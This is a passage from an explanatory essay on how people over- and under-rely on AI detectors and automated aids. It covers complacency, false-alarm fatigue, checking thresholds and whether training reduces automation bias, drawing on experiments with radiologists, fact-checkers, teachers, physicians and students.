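Asking for a verdict may not have made anyone more likely to follow it. The buyers chose themselves, and people were more likely to ask if they thought the detector was better than they were. Von Schenk and colleagues calculate that the results for automatic verdicts match what would happen if the roughly 30% who would have bought the verdict followed it as buyers did, and everyone else ignored it. Buyers weren't simply keener to accuse, either. Among people who asked for a verdict and didn't get one, 28% accused the writer, compared with 21% of those who never asked, a difference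 that was not statistically significant.

A newsroom with an optional detector could split in a similar way, with the journalists who open it following nearly everything it reports and their colleagues ignoring it. An average across the whole newsroom would hide both problems.

Whether participants were wrong to reject accusations depends on how bad a false one is. This detector flagged 81% of lies and 47% of true statements, so with equal numbers of each, a "lie" verdict was right 63% of the time. A judge who cares only about accuracy, and has no other evidence, should accept it. In general, accusing someone makes sense only if the probability of a lie exceeds

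cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed lie).

If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed lie, a judge should reject any accusation that is less than 67% likely to be right. With Loconte and colleagues' 89% accurate detector, rejecting an accusation on these grounds would require a false accusation to be about eight times as bad. Some teachers would say that wrongly accusing a student of cheating is at least that bad. If they rejected the detector's accusations for that reason, a researcher who scores decisions by accuracy would record underreliance, and more training on the detector would not settle the disagreement.

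The social consequences of accusing someone probably aren't the only cause. Loconte and colleagues told participants nothing about consequences for the writers, yet participants still softened the accusations. In the von Schenk experiment, how guilty people expected to feel about a false accusation did not predict whether they asked for the verdict.

### Too much faith in one's own evidence

Fact-checkers can look things up, whereas people judging a stranger's weekend plans can add almost nothing to a classifier's verdict. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 US adults each checked 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw the probability that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned to each statement being true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

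Participants got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by following GPT-4o. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own research was useful. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true, so they were often wrong even when they were sure.

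Two different mistakes could produce this pattern. People may think too little of the AI or too much of themselves. A simple model separates the two. If the person starts with no leaning either way, then

final odds = (odds implied by the AI)^b × (odds implied by the person's own evidence)^c.

When the two sources are independent, b and c should both equal 1. A lower value means the person gives that source too little weight, and a higher value means too much. The fact-checkers' estimates were b = 0.8 and c = 1.6. In a more detailed analysis, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correcting participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

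In Loconte and colleagues' study, participants who had a detector described as 89% accurate also rated their own performance slightly above the detector's, on average. People who rated themselves more highly tended to depart further from its scores, though the correlation was modest (0.34).

Professionals seem to make the other mistake, trusting AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, so agreement with the AI could reassure them even when both had made the same mistake. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports that fitting the same simple model to the radiologists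 gives b = 0.26 and c = 0.87. It suggests that professionals judge their own ability fairly well but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, since the two groups did completely different tasks.

In an earlier version of the radiology paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in combining the two sources, each case should usually go to a person alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help. The fact-checking researchers tested a version of this idea on new participants. When GPT-4o decided the statements on which its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest with its probability in view, 74.9% of the answers were right. When people decided every statement with the AI's help, 72.3% were right.

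As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by relying on it too little. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves. This prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. If they trusted the newer model more, the loss would be smaller.

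### False alarms and silly mistakes

Using a detector can also teach people to reject its verdicts. In the worked example, 490 of the 670 flags are false, and an analyst who reviews a queue like that soon learns that a flag is usually wrong. *False-alarm fatigue* is the resulting tendency to stop responding to alarms, including real ones.

The analyst is right that any given flag is probably false, but dismissing flags for that reason wastes the detector. Checking all 670 flags would find 180 fakes, or one for every 3.7 checks. If missing a fake is worse than doing about four checks, every flag is worth checking. Telling analysts to trust the tool would be a poor remedy, because they already know how often it is wrong. Raising the threshold or making each check quicker would address the actual problem, which is the time spent on false flags.

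People who are tired of a detector's flags may still trust it when it finds nothing wrong. In the deepfake experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants who thought a detector often raised false alarms became more willing to believe it when it passed an image as real. A security analyst could similarly ignore a tool's alerts but treat the absence of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

People's reliance on an aid depends on which cases it gets wrong, as well as how many. In laboratory experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that sometimes failed. When it failed on targets that people found easy, they trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult targets, and performed worse than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

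This reaction would be reasonable towards a human colleague, since someone who gets easy cases wrong probably can't do the hard ones, but software often fails in less familiar ways. A detector might flag an obviously genuine holiday photograph because of how a website compressed the file, yet still catch fakes that no person would notice. People also see a biased sample of its errors, because they recognise mistakes on easy items at once and may never learn about those on hard items. Training could therefore increase underreliance if a trainer fills a lesson with the detector's most absurd mistakes.

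### How one person makes both errors

A low opinion of AI doesn't reliably protect people from its mistakes. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. A checklist labelled each of the student's five answers right or wrong, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had.

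When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The AI label widened this gap by 22% after adjustment for differences between teachers. The label made no significant difference when the 5 was too generous. Teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place even when they thought the 5 came from a colleague, so most of the problem was deference to an existing mark.

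Yet these teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent and responsible for its decision. That explanation is shaky, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions and gave these ratings only after marking the work. The main result doesn't depend on this explanation, but every mark the teachers saw was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have rejected correct marks from an AI.

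The radiologists' estimated weights show how the same habit can cause both errors. Suppose an AI puts the chance of disease at 90%, its prediction is independent of the radiologist's reading, and the radiologist otherwise leans neither way.

| Radiologist's estimate from own reading | Correct combined estimate | Estimate with the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 41% |
| 45% | 88% | 60% |

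In the first case, the radiologist clears the patient, overruling a verdict that is probably right. In the second, the radiologist leans slightly towards "healthy", but giving the AI even a little weight changes the diagnosis to disease. If the patient is healthy, an experiment that counts accepted errors would record overreliance, although the radiologist gave the AI too little weight in both cases. Learning to trust the AI more would correct the first decision but make the radiologist even surer of the second.

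## Why people check less when a tool is usually right

After the training course ends, people keep learning about a detector from the cases they handle. Suppose a reviewer in the worked example starts out by rechecking every item the detector clears, and recognises half of the fakes among them. Only 20 of the 9,330 cleared items are fakes, so the reviewer finds one in about every 933 checks, or about one every 19 working days at 50 checks a day. When the reviewer skips a few checks on a busy afternoon, usually no fake gets through. If one does, the reviewer may never hear about it, and so may still believe that skipping the checks did no harm.

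In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) describe a feedback loop in which correct answers raise people's trust in a tool, so they put less effort into checking it. If nothing goes wrong, they check even less. In a second loop, noticing an error lowers their trust, and they resume checking. A reliable tool triggers the first loop far more often, and people who have stopped checking have fewer chances to notice the errors that would trigger the second.

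### Other tasks take the attention

Psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency mainly in terms of attention. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that it appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People attend to manual tasks such as flying the plane or answering the phone because these can't wait, while the automated task seems to run without help. The review found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not overcome it.

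Much of the explanation goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be part of the same work. Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants the software's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 malfunctions caught per block. For the others it alternated between the two levels. The researchers told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

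In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's misses they caught. In every later block, the group whose software had constant reliability caught significantly fewer. The group whose software changed in reliability was catching more than 80% after the fourth block. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, and the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

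The software's reliability made no significant difference, as long as it was constant. People supervising software that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did about as badly as people whose software missed 2. This casts doubt on the idea that people relax because a tool is usually right, since nobody would call software that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions "usually right". The researchers propose that people form an early impression of the automation and stop revising it when each encounter is like the last. But the experiment split only 24 participants four ways, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two levels of reliability.

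The lack of feedback on misses may also have mattered. If neither the software nor the participant caught a malfunction, the simulator corrected it after ten seconds, and during the task participants received feedback only for correct responses. A participant who had missed several malfunctions could therefore believe that nothing had gone wrong, much like a picture editor who has published a fake that nobody has exposed.

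The best evidence that competing tasks play a role comes from a condition in which participants only had to monitor. They caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The 1992 experiment supports the attentional account less well, because the people who neglected the gauges did no better at steering or managing fuel. Any attention they shifted to those tasks did not measurably improve their performance.

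Missing errors doesn't prove that someone checked too little. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a multi-task simulation ought to look at the automated task, and applies the result to earlier data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have, but they became more efficient over time. If complacency grew with experience, they should have become less efficient. This doesn't explain why they missed errors, but it does show that calling people complacent requires some standard for how much checking is enough.

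### When a check is worth its cost

A simple standard compares what a check can save with what it costs. Checking a verdict pays if

chance that the verdict is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss from the error > cost of the check.

In the worked example, 490 of the 670 flags are wrong. If a check takes ten minutes and catches half of the errors, checking a flag is worthwhile when an error would do more damage than losing about half an hour of work, or about 3 times the length of the check. Only 20 of the 9,330 clearances are wrong, so for those the threshold is about 155 hours, or about 930 times the length of the check. A newspaper could easily lose more than that by putting a fake photograph of a massacre on its front page. It would lose much less by illustrating a recipe with a fake photograph of a sandwich.

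The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. The detector and the catch rate are the same in every row of this table.

| Share of items that are synthetic | Loss needed to justify checking a flag | Loss needed to justify checking a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 times the cost | 930 times the cost |
| 20% | 11 times the cost | 78 times the cost |
| 50% | 38 times the cost | 21 times the cost |

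If missed fakes and false alarms are equally harmful, an analyst who moves from a general inbox to a fraud desk where half of the items are fake should start paying more attention to the items the tool clears than to those it flags. Even with identical software, the habit of ignoring cleared items, which was sensible in the first job, could be complacency in the second.

The formula also leaves out the harm that checks can do. If the reviewer wrongly calls 1% of the genuine cleared items fake, rechecking everything the detector cleared would catch 10 fakes but create about 93 false accusations. Unless a missed fake is much worse than a false accusation, that reviewer should accept most clearances without rechecking them, even if checking takes no time or effort.

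A low error rate doesn't justify ignoring a warning sign, because the 0.2% figure is an average over all cleared items. Suppose a cleared photograph has a shadow pointing the wrong way, and 5% of such photographs turn out to be fake. Checking it is worthwhile once the loss from a missed fake exceeds 40 times the cost of the check. An editor who skips that check because "the tool is nearly always right" is being complacent, although the same editor may be right to skip checking the next hundred photographs if they show no warning signs.

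A detector's error rate can also change without its users knowing, for example when a new language model comes out. If sensitivity in the worked example fell from 90% to 4%, the detector would clear 192 fakes instead of 20, and checking a clearance would be worthwhile if a missed fake cost at least about 99 times as much as a check. Someone who had stopped checking would probably not notice the change. Rechecking 500 randomly chosen clearances would find about five fakes after the change, compared with an average of about 0.5 before it. Occasional checks are therefore of some use for testing the detector, even when each one is very unlikely to find a fake.

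### The first failure and the second

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes research in Berlin that recorded exactly what people checked. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed faults. The readings that could confirm or contradict a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults by hand, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to verify the aid's answers.

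In the first of two experiments, 42 students used an aid that gave a run of correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of them followed the wrong diagnosis. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The students checked less over time, but mostly in a sensible way. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, and kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They were least thorough when checking took the most work, opening 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and completing 91.1% of the necessary steps for the hardest. This is roughly what someone weighing the effort of checking against its benefit would do, but the researchers had asked for complete checks.

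The second experiment tested whether a longer run of correct answers makes people more likely to accept a wrong one. It had 88 students in four groups of 22. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end, and half of the students also saw it make a mistake at the start.

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
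|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One mistake at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The longer run of good experience with the aid made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, those who had the longer run did slightly better. Seeing the aid make an early mistake mattered much more. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen one followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

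In the two groups that worked with the aid for longer, students who had seen an early mistake opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. Neither figure changed significantly over the two hours. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly even as their trust returned.

These results support only part of the learning loop. Noticing an error did make people check more, which supports planning such errors into training. But the experiment found no evidence that each additional success reduced checking further. Most of the decline may have already happened, because every student first practised with an aid that was always right. Or two hours may be too short, since Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects usually develop over months or years in real work.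 Only 11 students in the whole experiment followed the final wrong diagnosis, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Looking without seeing

The Berlin recordings also show that people can carry out a check and still miss the error. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right.

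In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked students what they had seen. Six of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not report them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the reading on their screens was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall every reading they had checked.

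This may help to explain the NHS mammography experiment, in which readers using AI missed many more cancers even though they looked at them only slightly less. It also makes complacency hard for an employer to detect. A log showing that an analyst opened every related record before closing an alert would look like proof of diligence. But if the analyst was complacent, the organisation would spend almost as much staff time as on a careful check, with almost no chance of catching an error.

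### A wrong answer is worse than no answer

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two ways an aid can fail. Participants ran another simulated industrial process and got used to an aid that performed perfectly over several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

Wrong advice and missing advice both made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the aid gave no answer, people mainly took longer, probably because they had to find the answer themselves.

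A detector that misses a fake usually still gives its user an answer, such as "No signs of AI". A mammogram that the software leaves unmarked is also an answer in practice. A detector gives no answer only when it reports that it could not analyse the item. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less confident. If their result carries over to AI detection, a video detector that returned no verdict on heavily compressed clips would do less harm than one that guessed.

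The evidence is less clear that people check worse when the software does more of the work. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens likens automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The first Berlin experiment only partly fits this pattern. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the third carried them out once the student approved. Students with the third aid skipped more of the verification on the hardest faults. But the number who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the aids (6, 7 and 5 out of 14, respectively).

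### Good detectors make their own misses rarer

In the worked example, one in every 50 items that a person screens without a detector is fake. Among the items the detector has cleared, only one in 467 is fake. If the detector's sensitivity improved from 90% to 99%, that would fall to about one in 4,700.

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Decades of laboratory research on vigilance have also found that people get worse at spotting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them, and trying harder often doesn't prevent this.

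Some deference to a tool that is usually right is good judgement. Suppose an odd-looking hand is ten times as likely in a fake picture as in a genuine one. Finding such a hand raises the chance that a picture is fake from 2% to 17% if the tool hasn't screened it, but only from 0.2% to 2% if the tool has cleared it. A reviewer should therefore need stronger evidence before contradicting a clearance, but should still look for it.

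The monitoring experiments don't really test how well people check a tool that rarely misses. Even the more reliable software missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, so a participant faced more misses in an hour than some reviewers would in a month. People monitored very well when it was their only task, but those sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so they don't show that someone who does nothing but review cleared items all day will stay alert.

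When fakes are rare, it is also hard to measure how well a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 10 of the 20 fakes among the items the tool cleared in the worked example, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

### Better tools and busier people

Professionals seem to respond to a tool's quality more than the flight-simulator participants did. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. He had predicted that people would put in less effort as the AI improved, so a better AI could lead to worse decisions overall. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker one. Only the recruiters with the weaker AI improved over time.

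A more accurate tool can leave more errors uncorrected if its user stops checking. For example, if a tool is wrong in 15% of cases and its user checks everything and catches half of the errors, 7.5% of cases remain wrong. If a better tool is wrong in 10% of cases but its user has stopped checking, all 10% remain wrong.

The second user may be acting reasonably. Employees do the checking, but their employer, or a patient or student, usually bears most of the loss from a mistake. If an employee bears a tenth of that loss, the total loss would have to be about 9,300 times the cost of a check, instead of 930 times, before checking a clearance was worth the employee's trouble. Skipping the check can therefore be a reasonable use of the employee's time even if it looks like complacency to the organisation, and another reminder to be careful would not change that.

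Usage data show that people check a tool less as they gain experience with it, but not whether they are wrong to do so. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers data on Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. New users let it work without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that the program asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply be changing a setting they never liked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it, leaving more trusting people among the experienced users. Anthropic believes that its models can handle more independence than people give them. If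 so, some of the abandoned approvals were never worth the time, but to confirm that, we would need to know how often the unapproved actions were wrong and how much damage they did.

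## Does teaching people about a tool make them defer to it?

A reviewer can use a good detector for weeks before noticing an error, and that experience can breed complacency. Teaching seems like a quick way to counter this, since a teacher can describe a dozen errors in an hour. But it could also make the complacency worse if people leave the course overconfident that they know when to trust the tool.

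Much depends on what the course covers. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue that teachers should explicitly aim for *calibrated trust*, meaning confidence that matches what a system can do. Most existing lessons don't seem to have that aim. The paper cites a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. In almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, where software learns from labelled examples, pupils only used or deployed a model. In another review, only about 3% of 133 activities covered both the technical and the social side of the same algorithm. A course for police officers may well be better than these school lessons, but if it only teaches them to operate the tool, it has the same shortcoming.

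Haritz and colleagues also describe two opposing effects. Knowing more about AI tends to lower people's trust in a system whose workings they can't see, while seeing more practical value in it tends to make them rely on it more. A typical staff course covers both the tool's limits and the time it will save, so the course's net effect on reliance can't be predicted from the syllabus.

To settle the question, an experiment needs to include some people who did not take the course. It also needs to give everyone both correct and wrong verdicts, so that researchers can measure both overreliance and underreliance.

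### How an explanation can backfire

The most direct evidence that teaching can increase deference comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its own answer. A picture editor using an image detector does a similar task.

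The students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. But explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised both their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

One plausible reason is that an explanation makes the errors seem limited to certain cases. Someone who doesn't know why a detector called a genuine photograph fake has to wonder about every other verdict, but hearing that it struggles with heavily compressed pictures lets them stop worrying about its verdicts on other pictures.

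That is sensible if the explanation is true. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in the worked example are heavily compressed and produce 80% of the false flags. The detector catches 90% of fakes whether or not they are heavily compressed.

| Type of picture | Chance that a flag is right if the explanation is true | Chance that a flag is right if false flags are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed | 8% | 27% |
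| Not heavily compressed | 60% | 27% |

An accurate explanation is very useful here because it lets editors distinguish flags that are nearly always wrong from flags that are usually right. But if the trainer is mistaken or is describing last year's version of the software, an editor who believes the explanation will think that a flag on an ordinary picture is 60% likely to be right when the real figure is 27%. That editor would have been better off with no explanation and a general wariness of the tool.

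Students who got no explanation distrusted reliable aids, so an explanation can also correct excessive distrust. An organisation with an excellent detector and sceptical staff might want this effect. But the explanation raised reliance regardless of the aid's accuracy. A trainer who explains a detector's weak points should therefore also give its error rate on everything else, and recheck that rate when the software changes.

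### People who knew the tool made mistakes

Simply telling people that a tool is fallible does little to stop them from deferring to it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always right.

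The aid gave six wrong directives, which the students could have caught by looking at another part of the same screen. On average, they followed 3.9 of the six. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those on average, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid and were watching for themselves. (They still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right.)

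These students hadn't forgotten the warning. When asked afterwards, they guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives had been correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its accuracy but still followed most of its mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A lesson on error rates might not change that feeling.

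Skitka next compared three kinds of instruction in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The aid again gave six wrong directives.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here are the errors people typically make with such aids | 2.59 |

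Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Its members had learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. They had also received the order to check, so the fairest comparison is with the group that received only the order. They followed about a fifth fewer wrong directives than that group, and a third fewer than the group that received the usual instructions.

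Ordering people to check had no significant effect by itself. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" added to every directive on the screen, but this had no significant effect either. The word appeared on correct and wrong directives alike, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. A second crew member didn't help either.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. This may be because a wrong directive can remind people of the lesson, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. If the same is true of AI detectors, teaching staff about automation bias could reduce the harm from false flags but leave them just as likely to overlook a fake that the detector has cleared.

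### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the best-taught group still followed 43% of the wrong directives, but they don't show that training is useless. In the journal version of the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe the training as successful against commission errors.

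Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in a companion NASA simulation that tested pilots in two-person crews. No pilots worked alone in that simulation, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

Skitka also gives no figures for how often each of the three groups ignored correct directives, so the trained group may have become better at telling wrong directives from right ones, or just less willing to follow any of them. The instruments were always right, so a student who checked them would have had no reason to ignore a correct directive. But the students also had to keep a symbol on a moving target, and they may have rejected some directives without checking the instruments to save time.

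### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A longer course for professionals might work better than a few minutes of instruction for students. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

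Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

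The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, 90.5% of answers were right with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The effect on the people who were misled was probably much larger than 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained an error, and consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. If the whole loss fell on those physicians in those three cases, it comes to about 40 points per case (14 ÷ 0.7 ÷ 0.5). This is a rough calculation from a small trial, but it better reflects how a wrong answer affects someone who reads it.

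Deference doesn't explain all of the loss, however. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without the tool, so part of the gap is presumably there because correct advice helped the comparison group.

This trial shows that 20 hours of AI training, including some on critical evaluation, did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped or bred overreliance, because every physician had taken the course. Without it, the loss might have been 25 points or 5. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomised trial, but all 60 participants had AI training, so it also has no untrained group for comparison. The same is true of a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a nudge on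 72 AI-trained physicians.

The physicians also had some excuse for trusting ChatGPT. Its unaltered recommendations were good, judging by how well the other group did with them. Nobody who had learned to use the ordinary tool would have expected it to be wrong half the time.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same harm?

A sceptic could object that the trial has little to do with AI, because wrong information misleads people wherever it comes from. The physicians' scores might have fallen just as far if a respected colleague had given them the same flawed recommendations.

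An earlier experiment supports this objection. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse, whichever label it carried. DeepLearning.AI's *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* reports that 27% of radiologists and 41% of less experienced physicians gave a wrong diagnosis after inaccurate advice.

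The experiment also casts doubt on courses whose main message is "be sceptical of AI". The radiologists were already sceptical. They rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, while the less specialised physicians did not. Yet inaccurate advice made diagnoses less accurate regardless of its supposed source. The radiologists were wrong less often than the other physicians, but that could simply be because they are better at reading X-rays.

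The source can matter in other settings. In an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, Greek teachers deferred more to an unfairly harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. And even if people treat a detector's mistakes exactly like a colleague's, the detector produces a verdict on every item in the queue, which most colleagues don't have time to do. So it matters little to an employer whether the problem is automation bias or just bad advice. It matters more to the course designer, because if people give too much weight to any confident second opinion, lessons on how to check a claim should do more good than lessons on how neural networks work.

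### A short lesson that made pupils reject correct answers

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The full lesson took 4.3 minutes on average, which is short even for workplace training.

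All the pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had chosen ones that looked plausible at first. The puzzles came from a competition for younger pupils but required careful reasoning.

| | Pupils who read the lesson | Pupils who read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

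Across both groups, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for correct answers but not for wrong ones. Pupils who had read the lesson correctly chose whether to use ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others.

The damage would be worse with a tool that is usually right. In the worked example, a reviewer whose behaviour changed by the same amounts would accept about 37 fewer wrong verdicts and reject about 1,700 more correct ones. This is only an illustration, since people would presumably react differently to a tool that was right 95% of the time.

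The experiment had so few pupils that the lesson's true effect on wrong answers could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 27 points to an increase of 13. The lesson may therefore have worked quite well or backfired.

The finding about correct answers depends partly on how the researchers set up the choice. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other options that did not include it. When ChatGPT was right, a pupil who declined because the lesson had encouraged independent work therefore counted as rejecting correct advice and could no longer give the right answer. In an office, someone who ignores a detector and investigates for themselves can still end up agreeing with it.

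Many pupils also couldn't have corrected ChatGPT however much they doubted it. They rejected its wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases (32%), when guessing among four options would give 25%. On two of the puzzles, they were right in 3 cases out of 35. A lesson about the tool can't give people the skill to do the task, and without that skill, people who reject a wrong answer are likely to replace it with another wrong one.

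Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because then they should have accepted fewer of its wrong answers as well. But pupils did accept slightly fewer, and the experiment was too small to distinguish a drop of 7 points from one of 18, so a general reluctance to accept ChatGPT's answers still fits the data. It also fits the finding that pupils who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones.

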